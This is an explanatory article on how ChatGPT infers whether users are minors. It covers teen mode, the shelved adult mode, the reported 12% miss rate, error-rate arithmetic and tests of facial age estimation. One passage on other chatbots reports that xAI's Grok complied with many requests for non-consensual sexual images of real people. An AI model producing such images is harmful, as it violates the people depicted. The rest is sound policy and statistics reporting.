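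None of these signals proves much alone. A YouTube account opened in 2007 must belong to an adult by now, unless someone has handed it on. But ChatGPT opened to the public only in November 2022, so a person who joined at 13 in its first days could still be 17 at the end of 2026. The model therefore has to combine several weak signals. OpenAI has not published how it does this, but Bayes' rule, the standard method for combining evidence, shows the principle.

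The calculation starts from the share of users who are minors. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users in January 2026, according to ARY News' *OpenAI rolls out age prediction on ChatGPT*. About 100 million people under 18 use it each week, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. If both figures are right, about one user in eight is a minor, so the odds that a random account belongs to a minor are 1 to 7. Each new piece of evidence multiplies those odds by how many times more common it is among minors than among adults. The multipliers below are invented.

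| Evidence about the account | Multiplier | Odds, minor to adult | Probability of a minor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 1 to 7 | 12.5% |
| Mostly asks about school subjects | 3 | 3 to 7 | 30% |
| Active mainly in the afternoon and evening | 2 | 6 to 7 | 46% |
| Gives an adult date of birth | ½ | 3 to 7 | 30% |

In the last row, an adult birth date lowers the probability that the user is a minor, because some minors give their real age, but it doesn't cancel the other evidence. A company that applied teen mode above 25% would flag this account, but one with a 50% threshold would not. The multiplication assumes that the signals are independent, but people who ask about school subjects tend to do so after school, so the second signal adds less than the table shows. A 19-year-old at university would produce much the same signals.

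Someone who gives an age of 15 therefore goes straight into teen mode without a prediction, but a stated age of 25 is only one more signal, and OpenAI warns that it may still place the account in ChatGPT for Teens. Users can see their age category in the account settings but can't change their date of birth there.

### What a flag does and how it can change

A flag does not close the account. In January, its main effect was to reduce exposure on ChatGPT to sexual, romantic or violent role play, graphic violence, risky viral challenges, depictions of self-harm, and material that promotes extreme beauty standards or unhealthy dieting. OpenAI also shows no adverts on flagged accounts and may limit some features.

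The relaunch as ChatGPT for Teens on August 18, 2026 added restrictions and features to the same flag. Lauren Jonas, OpenAI's head of youth and families, said the model should no longer call itself a friend or suggest that it has feelings (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT for Teens*). Break reminders come more often, and teenagers or their parents can set hours when the chatbot is unavailable. OpenAI has also added a homework reminder, which steers users who seem to want a finished assignment towards step-by-step help. An adult whom the model mistakes for a teenager now gets all of this too, so a false positive has worse consequences than it did in January, even if the error rate has not changed.

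Predictions can change in either direction. If an updated prediction moves an account into teen mode, OpenAI emails the user and prompts them to verify their age. An account leaves teen mode when ChatGPT "determines" that the user is 18 or older, or when a verified date of birth shows that they have turned 18. The first condition seems to include a revised prediction. If so, the system can correctly place a 16-year-old in teen mode in March and mistakenly remove the same user in June.

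The share of minors in the wrong version then depends on two monthly rates, and the first classification matters less and less. Suppose that each month the system wrongly releases 2% of the minors in teen mode and catches 10% of those it had missed. The share of missed minors settles where the two flows balance:

share missed × 10% = (1 − share missed) × 2%

This gives 2 ÷ 12, or about 17%, whether the system missed 5% or 40% of minors at launch. Halving the wrongful releases would lower the share to about 9%. OpenAI has not said how often it updates predictions or how many accounts move each way.

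### The planned adult mode

The ordinary version of ChatGPT, which minors get if the age check mistakes them for adults, does not write erotica. In October 2025 Altman promised to allow it for verified adults, and critics including the investor Mark Cuban and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, a campaign group, objected at once. Altman answered that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world" and compared the plan to R-rated films, as Fortune (2025) reported. Jenny Kim, a partner at the law firm Boies Schiller Flexner, questioned how the company would keep children out. OpenAI replied in a statement to Fortune (2025) a few days later, pointing to the age prediction system it was still building.

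OpenAI missed its December date for adult mode. That month Fidji Simo, its chief executive of applications, said she expected the feature in the first quarter of 2026. In January the company briefed its council on wellbeing and AI, eight researchers and other experts whose appointment it had announced hours before Altman's October post. According to the Journal's report, the council unanimously opposed the plan. One member pointed to users who had died by suicide after growing intensely attached to ChatGPT and said the feature could turn it into a "sexy suicide coach". According to The Decoder, OpenAI had by then made clear to its advisers that it would go ahead anyway.

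The council's members expected minors to find a way in, which is partly a matter of error rates, so a better age check would help. They also feared that erotica would make people emotionally dependent on the chatbot. A better age check would not solve this, because correctly classified adults are also at risk. OpenAI employees raised similar worries about compulsive use, a drift towards more extreme content and the displacement of real relationships. The company was also struggling to allow erotica while reliably blocking scenes of child sexual abuse or non-consensual sex. It planned to launch with text only, and a spokeswoman described the result as "smut rather than pornography", according to Futurism.

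In early March OpenAI postponed the launch of adult mode indefinitely. It said it wanted to concentrate on other products and that internal concerns and technical problems had also played a part, but that adult mode was still coming. Six months later there was still no date. *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), in the Manaus, Brazil, newspaper Crítica, reported on September 6 that ChatGPT was still restricting erotic requests after repeated delays. As of November, OpenAI's help page described age verification only as a way to remove teen protections and did not mention an adult mode, which suggests that the feature remains unreleased.

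### The 12% figure

The Journal's March 2026 report is also the source of the only public error figure for ChatGPT's age prediction. Other outlets repeat the figure but differ on when it applied. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*, the system was "at one point" mistaking underage users for adults about 12% of the time. The Decoder reports that this happened "at times", in "roughly 12 percent of cases". Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT's planned "adult mode" caused concern within OpenAI* gives the rate as "some 12% of the time" and does not specify when.

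"12% of the time" could mean that the system missed 12% of minors, that 12% of all its decisions were minors classed as adults, or that 12% of the accounts it classed as adult belonged to minors. With 100 million minors among 800 million users, the second meaning would have the system missing 96 million minors, and the third gives almost the same result if the system flags few adults. Such a system would hardly work at all, so the first meaning is by far the most likely. In the two-by-two table, it corresponds to a sensitivity of about 88%, which would still leave millions of minors in the ordinary version.

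The figure does not include the share of adults wrongly restricted, and without that, 88% is little help in judging the system. A program that put a random 88% of accounts into teen mode would also miss 12% of minors, but it would restrict 88% of adults. A system that missed 12% of minors and restricted 1% of adults would be impressive. The public evidence on adults consists of complaints, which don't reveal a rate. Soon after the January rollout, TechRadar reported that the system was tagging some adults as teenagers.

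The published accounts also do not give the ages of the minors. The invented example below applies the same miss rates, which rise with age, to two different mixes of users.

| Age | Minors missed at this age | Mix A: equal numbers | Mix B: mostly older |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 2% | 20% of minors | 10% of minors |
| 14 | 4% | 20% | 10% |
| 15 | 8% | 20% | 20% |
| 16 | 16% | 20% | 30% |
| 17 | 30% | 20% | 30% |
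| **All minors missed** | | **12%** | **16%** |

The same system misses 12% of one group and 16% of the other. In both groups it misses nearly a third of 17-year-olds, which the average doesn't show. Either result would reassure a reader who is mainly worried about 13-year-olds, but not one who thinks 17-year-olds need the same protection.

It also matters whether the 12% includes minors who gave their real age. Those users go into teen mode automatically, so age prediction can only miss minors who gave a false age. Suppose half of all minors give their real age. If the 12% covers only the other half, OpenAI misses 6% of minors overall. If it covers all minors, OpenAI misses 24% of those who gave a false age.

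To measure error rates, OpenAI needs accounts whose owners' true ages it knows, and each way of getting them can distort the result. Minors who admit their age at sign-up are easy to identify, but they may behave differently from those who lie. People who have verified their age with Persona are mostly adults, because adults have the most reason to do so. Recruiting teenagers with their parents' consent would give reliable ages, but families who volunteer may not be typical. Neither The Decoder nor Keegan explains how the figure was measured or whether it came from a pre-launch test or live accounts.

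The figure is also old. The phrase "at one point" implies that the rate had already changed by March, and OpenAI has probably kept refining the model since, as it promised in January. But a lower miss rate would not prove that the model had improved, because a company can miss fewer minors by flagging more accounts.

The effect of the 12% on adult mode would have depended on how OpenAI planned to control access. ARY News reported that mature content would be for users who verified their age. Under that design, minors misclassified as adults would still have had to get past Persona. If all of them had tried and one in ten had succeeded, 1.2% of minors would have reached the erotica. OpenAI told Fortune that users whose age it could not confidently confirm would get the under-18 version, and that adults could prove their age to unlock adult features. This leaves open whether a user the model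 confidently judged to be an adult would have needed proof. If not, the full 12% could have got in, as The Decoder assumed when it warned about millions of teenagers.

### What OpenAI and the courts have added since

OpenAI has given no error rate in its announcements of September 2025, January 2026 and August 2026, or on the November help page. In August it began to publish more about teenagers, adding tests for under-18s to its system cards, the safety documents that accompany its models. The tests cover self-harm, eating disorders, violence, age-restricted goods and sexual content. They measure how a model answers once the system treats the user as a teenager, not how often the system recognises one. The missing parental alerts in Fowler (2026), *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, don't measure this either, because the testers used accounts already linked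 to a parent and ChatGPT did not have to infer that the user was a child.

A lawsuit could force OpenAI to disclose its figures, but Florida's case against the company starts from a different claim. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed on June 1, alleges that the free version of ChatGPT has "no gatekeeping or age verification mechanism whatsoever" and that the paid version asks for an age without checking it. The first allegation is defensible if "verification" means checking a document or a face, since OpenAI lets flagged users carry on in teen mode without either. But the passage does not mention age prediction, which had by then been running for more than four months, so it is out of date as a description of everything OpenAI does about age.

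The same complaint includes an unsourced estimate that tens of thousands of ChatGPT users in Florida alone are under 13. Altman has said that ChatGPT is for people aged 13 and up, but OpenAI's age prediction looks for users under 18. A 10-year-old correctly flagged as under 18 therefore counts as a success in the two-by-two table but still ends up in a product designed for teenagers. Florida argues that federal privacy rules require parental consent before a company knowingly collects data from a child that young. A company cannot tell which users those rules cover from a system that only sorts them into over and under 18.

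### Other chatbots

Other companies have disclosed even less. According to the Age Verification Providers Association, none of the companies behind the major AI assistants has published error rates or disclosed any safety margin it applies around the age of 18. The association said that all of these assistants rely mainly on inference and on the age users give. At least one widely used service, which the association does not name, restricts new accounts until it has enough conversation to infer that the user is an adult. Most services add restrictions only when they suspect that a user is a child.

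Judging by Koh's comparison from August 2026, the companies differ more in how they treat suspected minors than in how they infer age. Anthropic requires an account to use Claude, so it has a history to analyse, and it disables the accounts of suspected minors. Google lets minors with accounts use Gemini but stops it from claiming to be a person, professing human emotions or playing harmful characters. These limits also cover minors who give Google their real age, but not children who use Gemini without signing in. ChatGPT has the same gap because it doesn't require registration either. A published miss rate for either service would cover only signed-in users, so the share of all minors missed would be higher.

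Character.AI has barred under-18s from open-ended chats since 2025, after parents and safety experts raised concerns about teenagers' conversations with its characters. These chats are its main attraction, so teenagers have a stronger reason to lie about their age there than on ChatGPT, where they would only get a gentler version. The same detection method would probably miss more minors on Character.AI, so an error rate measured on one service can't be applied to another. Koh gives no error rate for any of the companies.

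The public record on xAI's chatbot, Grok, is more about what it produces than who uses it. In January 2026 Grok complied with large numbers of requests for sexual images of real people without their consent on X, the social network it is built into. X responded by restricting edits that put real people in revealing clothes and by limiting image generation and editing to paying subscribers. Requiring payment keeps out some children, but it is a poor substitute for an age check because it also excludes most adults and admits any teenager with a card. The trade body's statement about unpublished error rates would cover xAI and Meta, which runs its own assistant inside its social networks, but it names neither company. An assistant inside a social network could draw on years of a user's activity from before their first conversation, which ChatGPT does not have.

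## How many people a given error rate affects

The 12% miss rate reported for ChatGPT is the only public error figure for a chatbot's age check, and nobody has published the matching figure for adults. Estimating how many people an error rate affects also requires assumptions about how many accounts there are, how many belong to minors, and what happens when the company checks an account again. The calculations below use round numbers for an imaginary service roughly the size of ChatGPT and change one assumption at a time.

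### A service with one billion accounts

The starting assumptions are:

- The service has 1 billion accounts, each belonging to one person.
- Minors hold 100 million of the accounts and adults hold 900 million.
- The check has a sensitivity of 88%, the most likely meaning of the 12% figure.
- Every flagged account goes into teen mode, and no adult has appealed yet.

If the check examines every account once, it misses 12 million minors. The number of adults it restricts depends on its specificity. No chatbot company has given a figure for this, so the table uses three assumed values.

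| Specificity | Minors missed | Minors flagged | Adults restricted | Share of flags that belong to minors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12 million | 88 million | 90 million | 49% |
| 95% | 12 million | 88 million | 45 million | 66% |
| 99% | 12 million | 88 million | 9 million | 91% |

At 90% specificity, the check puts more adults than minors in teen mode. At 99%, it still restricts 9 million adults. Each percentage point of specificity changes the number of adults restricted by 9 million, while each point of sensitivity changes the number of minors missed by 1 million. The two numbers are equal when specificity is about 98.7%.

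ChatGPT is somewhat larger than this. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reported 1.2 billion weekly users on September 29, 2026. Multiplying every figure in the table by 1.2 gives 14.4 million missed minors and between 10.8 million and 108 million restricted adults. The smaller total is closer to ChatGPT's size in March, when the Wall Street Journal reported the only published number of minors, 100 million a week. CTV News reported that OpenAI had reached 900 million weekly users in late February, so about one user in nine was a minor. If that share has held, ChatGPT now has about 133 million users under 18.

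User totals also don't exactly match the number of people. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users*, a footnote in a 2025 study by OpenAI and academic researchers shows that OpenAI counted signed-in users by their logins and everyone else by a cookie, a small file that a website leaves in the browser. A person who has two accounts, or who deletes the cookie and comes back, counts twice. Nobody outside the company knows how many separate people the 1.2 billion represents, or whether OpenAI still counts this way. If the average user had 1.2 accounts, the 12 million missed accounts in the model would belong to 10 million minors. Shared accounts have the opposite effect, since a family that uses one login in a parent's name counts as a single adult.

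The model also gives all adults the same chance of a wrong flag, which no real check does. In a post on Educated Guesswork, Rescorla combined failure rates that Yoti supplied for face scans at a challenge age of 20 with estimates of who visits two websites. He roughly calculated that the scan would wrongly reject 6.9% of adults on Facebook and 13.5% on Pornhub, because people aged 18 to 24 make up 15.5% of Facebook's traffic and 31% of Pornhub's. At those rates, the same software at the same setting would wrongly reject 62 million or 122 million out of 900 million adults. An error rate measured on a service with older users will therefore be too low for a chatbot popular with students.

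### How many chatbot users are minors

British survey data provide a check on the assumption that a tenth of accounts belong to minors. On November 24, 2026, the regulator published new research under the headline Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026). The details appear in Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK*: 81% of 11- to 17-year-olds had used a chatbot in the previous six months, compared with 64% of adults. People aged 11 to 17 make up roughly a tenth of the UK population aged 11 and over. The share of minors among users is then

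(0.1 × 81%) ÷ (0.1 × 81% + 0.9 × 64%) ≈ 12%

This is close to the one in nine implied by the ChatGPT figures, although the two were measured very differently. Ofcom asked about any use of any chatbot within six months, and the 81% leaves out children under 11. The UK also has an older population than many countries where chatbots are popular. In a country where 11- to 17-year-olds made up 16% of people aged 11 and over, the same rates of use would make 19% of users minors. If that share held across the billion-account service, it would have 190 million minors, and its age check would miss about 23 million of them.

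Of the British children who use chatbots, 35% do so daily. If the same share of the 12 million missed minors did, more than 4 million of them would be using the ordinary version on any given day. Over half of the British children who use chatbots do so for homework or hobbies, and 9% of users aged 8 to 17 have turned to one for company or someone to talk to. If the missed minors behave like British children in general, about 1 million of them would have done the same. Children of the Digital Age's *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (2026) describes conversations that begin with a homework question and end with a problem involving a friend.

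The 100 million figure may itself be too high or too low, since The Decoder does not explain how OpenAI arrived at it. A count of users who say they are under 18 leaves out those who lie. Biometric Update's *Kids are bypassing weak age assurance measure in droves* makes this objection to Instagram's statement that only 8% of its users are aged 13 to 16. If 22% of minors gave an adult age, a service with 100 million self-declared minors would really have about 128 million.

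The company could instead count the accounts its own software flags, and that count would include adults. Anyone who knows the error rates can correct for this:

number of minors = (flagged accounts − false positive rate × all accounts) ÷ (sensitivity − false positive rate)

The false positive rate is the share of adults wrongly flagged, or 1 minus specificity. Suppose the software flags 100 million of the billion accounts and has a sensitivity of 88%. If its specificity is 99%, the service has about 103 million minors. If it is 95%, the service has about 60 million. If it is 90%, the formula gives zero, because wrongly flagging 10% of a billion adults would account for all 100 million flags. A company therefore cannot use its flags to work out how many minors it has without knowing its false positive rate.

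### Minors who give their real age

Since age prediction can only miss minors who gave an adult age, the number missed depends on how many lie. The best evidence on this comes from a YouGov survey for Ofcom. In August 2024, 22% of 8- to 17-year-olds with a social media profile had a stated age of at least 18, as did 20% of those aged 8 to 15. The rate among 16- and 17-year-olds must therefore be higher, perhaps between 25% and 30%. So the minors most likely to pose as adults seem to be those who are hardest for software to tell from adults.

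The survey covered social media, and no comparable figure seems to exist for chatbots. The same series won't provide a newer figure either, because Ofcom has cancelled *Children's online 'user ages' Wave 5*. According to its announcement, the regulator's new child protection codes and other changes online mean that the method is no longer feasible. Ofcom published a different measure in May 2026. According to PocketGamer.biz's *Ofcom warns children remain exposed to online safety risks*, 51% of 8- to 17-year-olds on popular services had been asked to prove their age, and 5% said they had bypassed a check. The 5% can't replace the 22%, because children whose false birth dates were never questioned had no check to bypass.

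A report by the Irish charity CyberSafeKids, covered in The Irish Times' *Measures to keep young children from accessing online platforms failing, says report* (2026), found that YouTube, TikTok, Snapchat and Instagram still relied solely on self-declared age when someone opened an account, so users could lie about their age.

Some children end up with a false adult age without ever claiming to be 18. A nine-year-old who claims to be 13 to join a service will be listed as 18 at age 14. A child who did this in ChatGPT's first weeks will be listed as 18 during 2027. The share of minors on ChatGPT with adult birth dates could therefore rise even if no more children lie.

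If the 22% figure applies to the model's 100 million minors, 22 million pose as adults and 78 million go into teen mode based on the age they give. The check then has to find 22 million minors among 922 million accounts, so prevalence falls from 10% to 2.4%. At 88% sensitivity, it catches 19.4 million and misses 2.6 million. At 95% specificity, it still restricts 45 million of the 900 million adults, so only 30% of flagged accounts belong to minors. The table shows how these results change with the number of minors who lie about their age.

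| Minors posing as adults | Minors missed | Prevalence among checked accounts | Flags that are correct at 95% specificity | Flags that are correct at 99% specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 1.2 million | 1.1% | 16% | 49% |
| 22 million | 2.6 million | 2.4% | 30% | 68% |
| 50 million | 6 million | 5.3% | 49% | 83% |
| All 100 million | 12 million | 10% | 66% | 91% |

The figure falls from 66% to 30% because minors who gave their real age are no longer in the group the software examines, so its easy successes are no longer counted. The software has not got worse, and it does not restrict more adults. A company could describe the same situation more favourably by counting everyone in teen mode, including those who gave their real age. That group would contain 97 million minors and 45 million adults, making it 68% minors. Both percentages are correct, but only the 30% measures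 how often the software is right when it contradicts a user.

The estimate of 2.6 million missed minors assumes that the 12% error rate covers only minors who lie about their age. If it covers all minors, the software misses 12 million of the 22 million who lied and detects only about 45% of the minors it was built to find. The published rate is therefore consistent with anywhere from 2.6 million to 12 million missed minors.

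### Repeating the check

The figures so far are for a single check. If a service checks the same accounts every month, the number of people it misclassifies over a year depends on whether its errors are random each time or recur for the same people.

At a specificity of 99%, the service wrongly restricts 9 million adults in any one month and issues 108 million wrong flags over a year. If the errors fall on adults at random each month, 11.4% of adults, or 102 million people, receive at least one wrong flag during the year, and most of them spend a single month in teen mode. If the errors fully recur, only the same 9 million adults are restricted, for all twelve months. The middle row below assumes that half of each month's errors fall on the same people and half at random.

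| Share of errors that recur | Adults restricted in any one month | Adults restricted at least once in a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 million | 102 million (11.4%) |
| Half | 9 million | 57 million (6.3%) |
| All | 9 million | 9 million (1%) |

A company that reported its error rate every month would publish 1% in all three cases. The figures above assume that each month's result replaces the last. If the service instead kept every flag until the user proved their age, random errors would accumulate, and 102 million adults would be in teen mode by the end of the year unless they verified. If each verified once, the company would have to process 102 million selfies or documents, compared with 9 million if the same adults were wrongly flagged every month.

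Keeping old flags has the opposite effect on minors. If the check examines all 100 million minors, its errors are random, and each new result replaces the old one, the check misses a new random set of 12 million each month. Over a year, 78 million minors (1 − 0.88¹² = 78%) would spend at least one month in the ordinary version. If flags stay in place instead, the number of missed minors falls to 1.4 million after the second check and about 170,000 after the third. If the check makes the same errors every time, the same 12 million minors stay in the ordinary version under either policy. Like lowering the threshold, making flags permanent catches more minors and restricts more adults.

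Errors in age inference probably recur more often than not, since a 19-year-old student who asks about coursework in the evenings will do so next month as well. But a 17-year-old's habits may look more adult in the summer holidays, and the company may retrain the software. Random and recurring errors also combine. Rescorla notes that someone whose hormone level is naturally close to a pregnancy test's threshold is more likely to get a wrong result from a slightly faulty strip. Similarly, the adults who move in and out of teen mode would mostly be people whose habits put them near the threshold. If an updated model misclassified a new group of adults, the total number affected would rise all at once, even if each version always misclassified the same people.

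### Which unknown changes the totals most

The next table starts from a version of the model that assumes 22 million minors posing as adults, 88% sensitivity, 95% specificity and a single check. In that version, the check misses 2.6 million minors and restricts 45 million adults. Each row changes only one assumption.

| What changes | Range tried | Minors missed | Adults restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
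| Specificity | 99% to 90% | 2.6 million | 9 million to 90 million |
| Sensitivity for minors who lie | 95% to 45% | 1.1 million to 12.1 million | 45 million |
| Minors posing as adults | 10 million to 50 million | 1.2 million to 6 million | 45 million |
| All minors on the service | 60 million to 190 million | 1.6 million to 5 million | 47 million to 41 million |
| Total accounts | 1 billion to 1.2 billion | 2.6 million to 3.2 million | 45 million to 54 million |
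| Twelve monthly checks, counting anyone misjudged at least once | Fully recurring to fully random errors | 2.6 million to 17 million | 45 million to 414 million |

The number of adults restricted at any one time depends most on specificity, and it varies tenfold across a range of specificities that nobody outside the companies can narrow. The number of minors missed depends most on sensitivity among minors who lie about their age, and it varies more than tenfold. When the count covers a year, whether errors recur matters about as much as either. The total number of accounts matters least, and is the only one of these quantities that OpenAI regularly publishes.

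The ranges are a matter of judgement, and a narrower range for specificity would make it look less important. But the service has so many adult users that the ranking is hard to change. In this version of the model, one percentage point of specificity changes the outcome for 9 million adults, while one point of sensitivity changes it for 220,000 minors. A company that cut its miss rate from 12% to 7% by accepting a false positive rate one point higher would protect 1.1 million more minors and restrict 9 million more adults. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much each error harms the person affected, which these counts don't measure.

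### Would "millions" of minors have reached adult content?

The Decoder warned that millions of teenagers could get access to erotic chats, and its multiplication is right, since 12% of 100 million is 12 million. Concluding that this many minors would read erotica also assumes that the 12% applies to all minors and that being classed as an adult would have been enough to unlock adult mode. The table varies both assumptions. Its last column uses the previous section's invented figure of one minor in ten getting past a further check by Persona.

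| What the 12% covers | Minors with access if no further proof is needed | Minors with access if one in ten passes a further check |
|---|---|---|
| All minors | 12 million | 1.2 million |
| Only minors who pose as adults (22 million) | 2.6 million | 260,000 |

These are upper limits because they assume that every misclassified minor would have tried to open the feature. If "millions" means at least 2 million, the warning holds only if at least one in six misclassified minors would have tried in the top left case, and three in four in the bottom left case. With a further check, the warning fails in both cases unless far more than one in ten minors could pass it.

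The warning was therefore plausible if OpenAI had meant to rely on its predictions alone, and probably exaggerated if it had asked every adult mode user for proof of age. Adult mode still seems to be unreleased, but the minors the software misses are already using the ordinary version of ChatGPT.

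## How accurate facial age estimation is when tested

Adults whom ChatGPT mistakes for teenagers can leave teen mode by sending a selfie to Persona. Other services that infer age also use face scans as a second check. Errors in these scans leave some adults under restrictions meant for minors and let some minors avoid them.

NIST runs the largest tests of facial age estimation, using photographs from US government files. Yoti publishes its own test results, and Australia's government funded an Age Assurance Technology Trial in 2025. For teenagers, the average errors in these tests range from about one year to more than nine, depending on the software and the photographs.

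### How software turns a face into an age

A facial age estimator is usually a neural network, a program that learns from examples. Its developers train it on photographs of people until its estimates come close to their true ages. According to an assessment by Rescorla and colleagues for the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy centre, the program can give a single most likely age, a yes or no for a given age threshold, or a probability for each possible age.

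Whether a service uses the most likely age or the average can change its decision. Suppose the software estimates a 15% chance that a person is 16, 25% that they are 17, 30% that they are 18, 20% that they are 19 and 10% that they are 20. The most likely age is 18, but the average is 17.85, and there is a 40% chance that the person is a minor. A service with a pass mark of 18 would accept this person if it used the most likely age and reject them if it used the average.

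Rounding also affects error rates. Unissey, a French developer, estimates ages in whole years. When NIST accepted everyone whom Unissey's software estimated to be 25 or over, 10.7% of boys aged 14 to 17 got through. Unissey's own yes-or-no function accepted only people estimated to be over 25, and 6.1% of the boys got through. Hanaoka and colleagues found no evidence that a program built to answer yes or no does better than one that estimates an age and compares it with the threshold.

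Software can estimate different ages from two frames of the same video. Light, focus, head angle, expression, make-up and even dry skin all alter the picture, and a shadow or a frown can look like a crease. Developers of face recognition software have largely overcome this problem by training on varied pictures of the same person, since identity stays constant. Hanaoka and colleagues are unsure whether age estimation can become equally steady. In their test on Noah Kalina's daily self-portraits, the average change from one day's estimate to the next was between one and three years, depending on the algorithm. Using a whole video might give a steadier estimate than one photograph, but Rescorla and colleagues know of no comprehensive study that has measured this.

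### NIST's tests on government photographs

For the August 2025 edition of their evaluation, Hanaoka and colleagues ran 33 algorithms from 20 developers on more than 11 million photographs.

| Photographs | Number | Where officials took them | Size and quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visa | 6.2 million | US consular offices in Mexico | 252 × 300 pixels; some are photographs of paper prints |
| Mugshot | 1.5 million | US police bookings | Often 480 × 600 pixels; mostly sharp and well lit |
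| Application | 1.1 million | US immigration offices | 300 × 300 pixels; facing the camera, plain background |
| Border | 2.7 million | US border crossings, by webcam | 240 × 300 pixels; often dim, with the head turned |

Only the visa set includes children under 14. It has between 94,000 and 99,000 photographs for each year of age from 13 to 17. The table gives the mean absolute error, in years, for four of the algorithms.

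| True age | Regula (July 2025) | Yoti (July 2025) | Yoti (September 2023) | Viante.AI (November 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 1.73 | 1.77 | 2.17 | 2.57 |
| 14 | 1.98 | 1.76 | 2.35 | 3.99 |
| 15 | 2.13 | 1.85 | 2.61 | 5.38 |
| 16 | 2.21 | 2.02 | 2.85 | 6.19 |
| 17 | 2.20 | 2.23 | 3.06 | 6.54 |
| **Simple average** | **2.05** | **1.93** | **2.61** | **4.93** |

These errors are larger at 17 than at 13, which is a problem for a check at 18. Yoti's July 2025 algorithm estimated age to within a year for only 38% of 17-year-olds.

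Facial age estimation software has improved over the past decade. According to NIST, the best algorithm in 2014 had a mean absolute error of 4.3 years on some 6 million visa photographs of people of all ages. Regula's algorithm now has an error of 2.6 years on the same kind of photographs. Recent gains for teenagers are smaller. Biometric Update's *Yoti trumpets NIST age estimation results and testing plans* reported in October 2024 that Yoti's algorithm had an error of 1.88 years for 13- to 16-year-olds, the lowest at the time. Yoti's next algorithm, nine months later, had an error of 1.85 years.

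For a check at 18, the share of minors who pass matters more than the average error. Hanaoka and colleagues measured that share on the application photographs, averaged across both sexes and six regions of birth. With a challenge age of 25, the best algorithm, from the French company Idemia, passed 1.9% of 17-year-olds. Yoti's passed 6.7%, and the worst passed 52%. Of the 33 algorithms, 14 stayed within New York's limits for social media at every age from 14 to 17.

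NIST has since updated the evaluation, adding a newer Yoti algorithm and one from the Swiss firm Privately in the January 2026 edition, according to Biometric Update's *Latest NIST FATE sees two new algorithms, fresh focus on interocular distance*. Dermalog, a German company, had the lowest rate of wrongly passed people in the May update, 1.7% at a challenge age of 25, Biometric Update reported. The margin of error was one percentage point, so Dermalog's lead may be due to chance. In August 2025, its two algorithms had passed 13% and 15% of 17-year-olds at the same challenge age. The figures may not cover the same ages, but the change in rank suggests that a vendor's results can go out of date within a year.

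### Yoti's figures and the Australian trial

Yoti reports much smaller errors than NIST. In his post on Educated Guesswork, Rescorla compares NIST's mean absolute error of 2.67 years for 13- to 17-year-olds, on visa photographs, with Yoti's 1.1 years, on images of 720 × 800 pixels. Rescorla and colleagues give nearly identical figures, 2.63 and 1.1, but for 18-year-olds, and say Yoti's images were taken on mobile phones. It is unclear which age group Yoti's figure covers.

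The Australian trial supports Yoti's account. According to Rescorla and colleagues, it measured a mean absolute error of 1.0 years for Yoti's software on 18-year-olds. Even with an error that small, the software accepted 25% of 17-year-olds and rejected more than half of 18-year-olds when the pass mark was exactly 18. It therefore tended to underestimate the age of the 18-year-olds in these photographs.

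The trial also tested Borderage, a Needemand product that estimates age from hand movements. It wrongly accepted one of the seven 17-year-olds tested, or 14.29%. With so few people, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to nearly 60%.

### Why the results differ

Rescorla attributes the difference between NIST's and Yoti's figures to image quality. Yoti's images have seven to eight times as many pixels as NIST's visa photographs, and an iPhone 12, released in 2020, takes pictures far larger than either. If he is right, NIST's figures overstate the errors of a service that scans faces with modern phones.

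Image size probably explains only part of the gap, because some of it may come from comparing old software with new. The 2.67 years that Rescorla quotes is close to the 2.61-year error of Yoti's 2023 algorithm. The 2025 version cut the error to 1.93 years on the same small photographs, which is nearly half the distance to 1.1.

Accuracy also depends on how the photograph is taken. Border and application photographs are both small, but the border ones are taken by webcam while travellers are in a hurry. Hanaoka and colleagues tested Yoti's 2025 algorithm on both sets with a challenge age of 25. Among 14- to 17-year-olds, 0.8% of boys passed on application photographs and 7.7% on border photographs. For girls, the figures were 5.6% and 19.7%. Most algorithms did worse on the border photographs, though Unissey's did slightly better.

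Poor pictures can also make adults look too young. At a challenge age of 25, an algorithm from Ondato, an identity-checking company, failed 5.5% of 30-year-old women born in East Asia on application photographs and 40% on border photographs. A chatbot user who takes a selfie on a laptop in a dark bedroom may get a result closer to the border figure, even with a better camera than the one at the airport.

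The two sources' pass rates for the oldest minors differ more than tenfold, while their average errors differ by less than a factor of two. Yoti reports that 99.3% of 13- to 17-year-olds are placed under 21, so fewer than 1% would pass a challenge age of 21. On NIST's application photographs, Yoti's 2025 algorithm needed a challenge age of 23 to keep the share of 16-year-olds who pass below 10%, and 24 for 17-year-olds, so more than 10% of both groups would pass at 21. Yoti's figure also includes 13- and 14-year-olds, who are easier to recognise.

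### What a challenge age of 20 or 25 does

Results for Regula's algorithm show what a company gains and loses by raising its pass mark. NIST published the share of people who passed at 25 for every year of age from 14 to 34, but not the share who passed at 20. Hanaoka and colleagues note that results roughly carry over when a person's age and the pass mark move by the same number of years, so a 17-year-old facing a pass mark of 20 has about the same chance of passing as a 22-year-old facing 25. The middle column of the table below relies on that rule, and the last column uses NIST's measurements, averaged across both sexes and all six regions.

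| True age and error | Challenge age 20 (estimated) | Challenge age 25 (measured) |
|---|---|---|
| 14, wrongly passes | 8% | 0.1% |
| 15, wrongly passes | 12% | 0.4% |
| 16, wrongly passes | 19% | 1.2% |
| 17, wrongly passes | 27% | 2.4% |
| 18, wrongly fails | 62% | 96% |
| 19, wrongly fails | 50% | 92% |
| 20, wrongly fails | 39% | 88% |
| 22, wrongly fails | 20% | 73% |
| 25, wrongly fails | 5% | 39% |
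| 29, wrongly fails | 1% | 8% |

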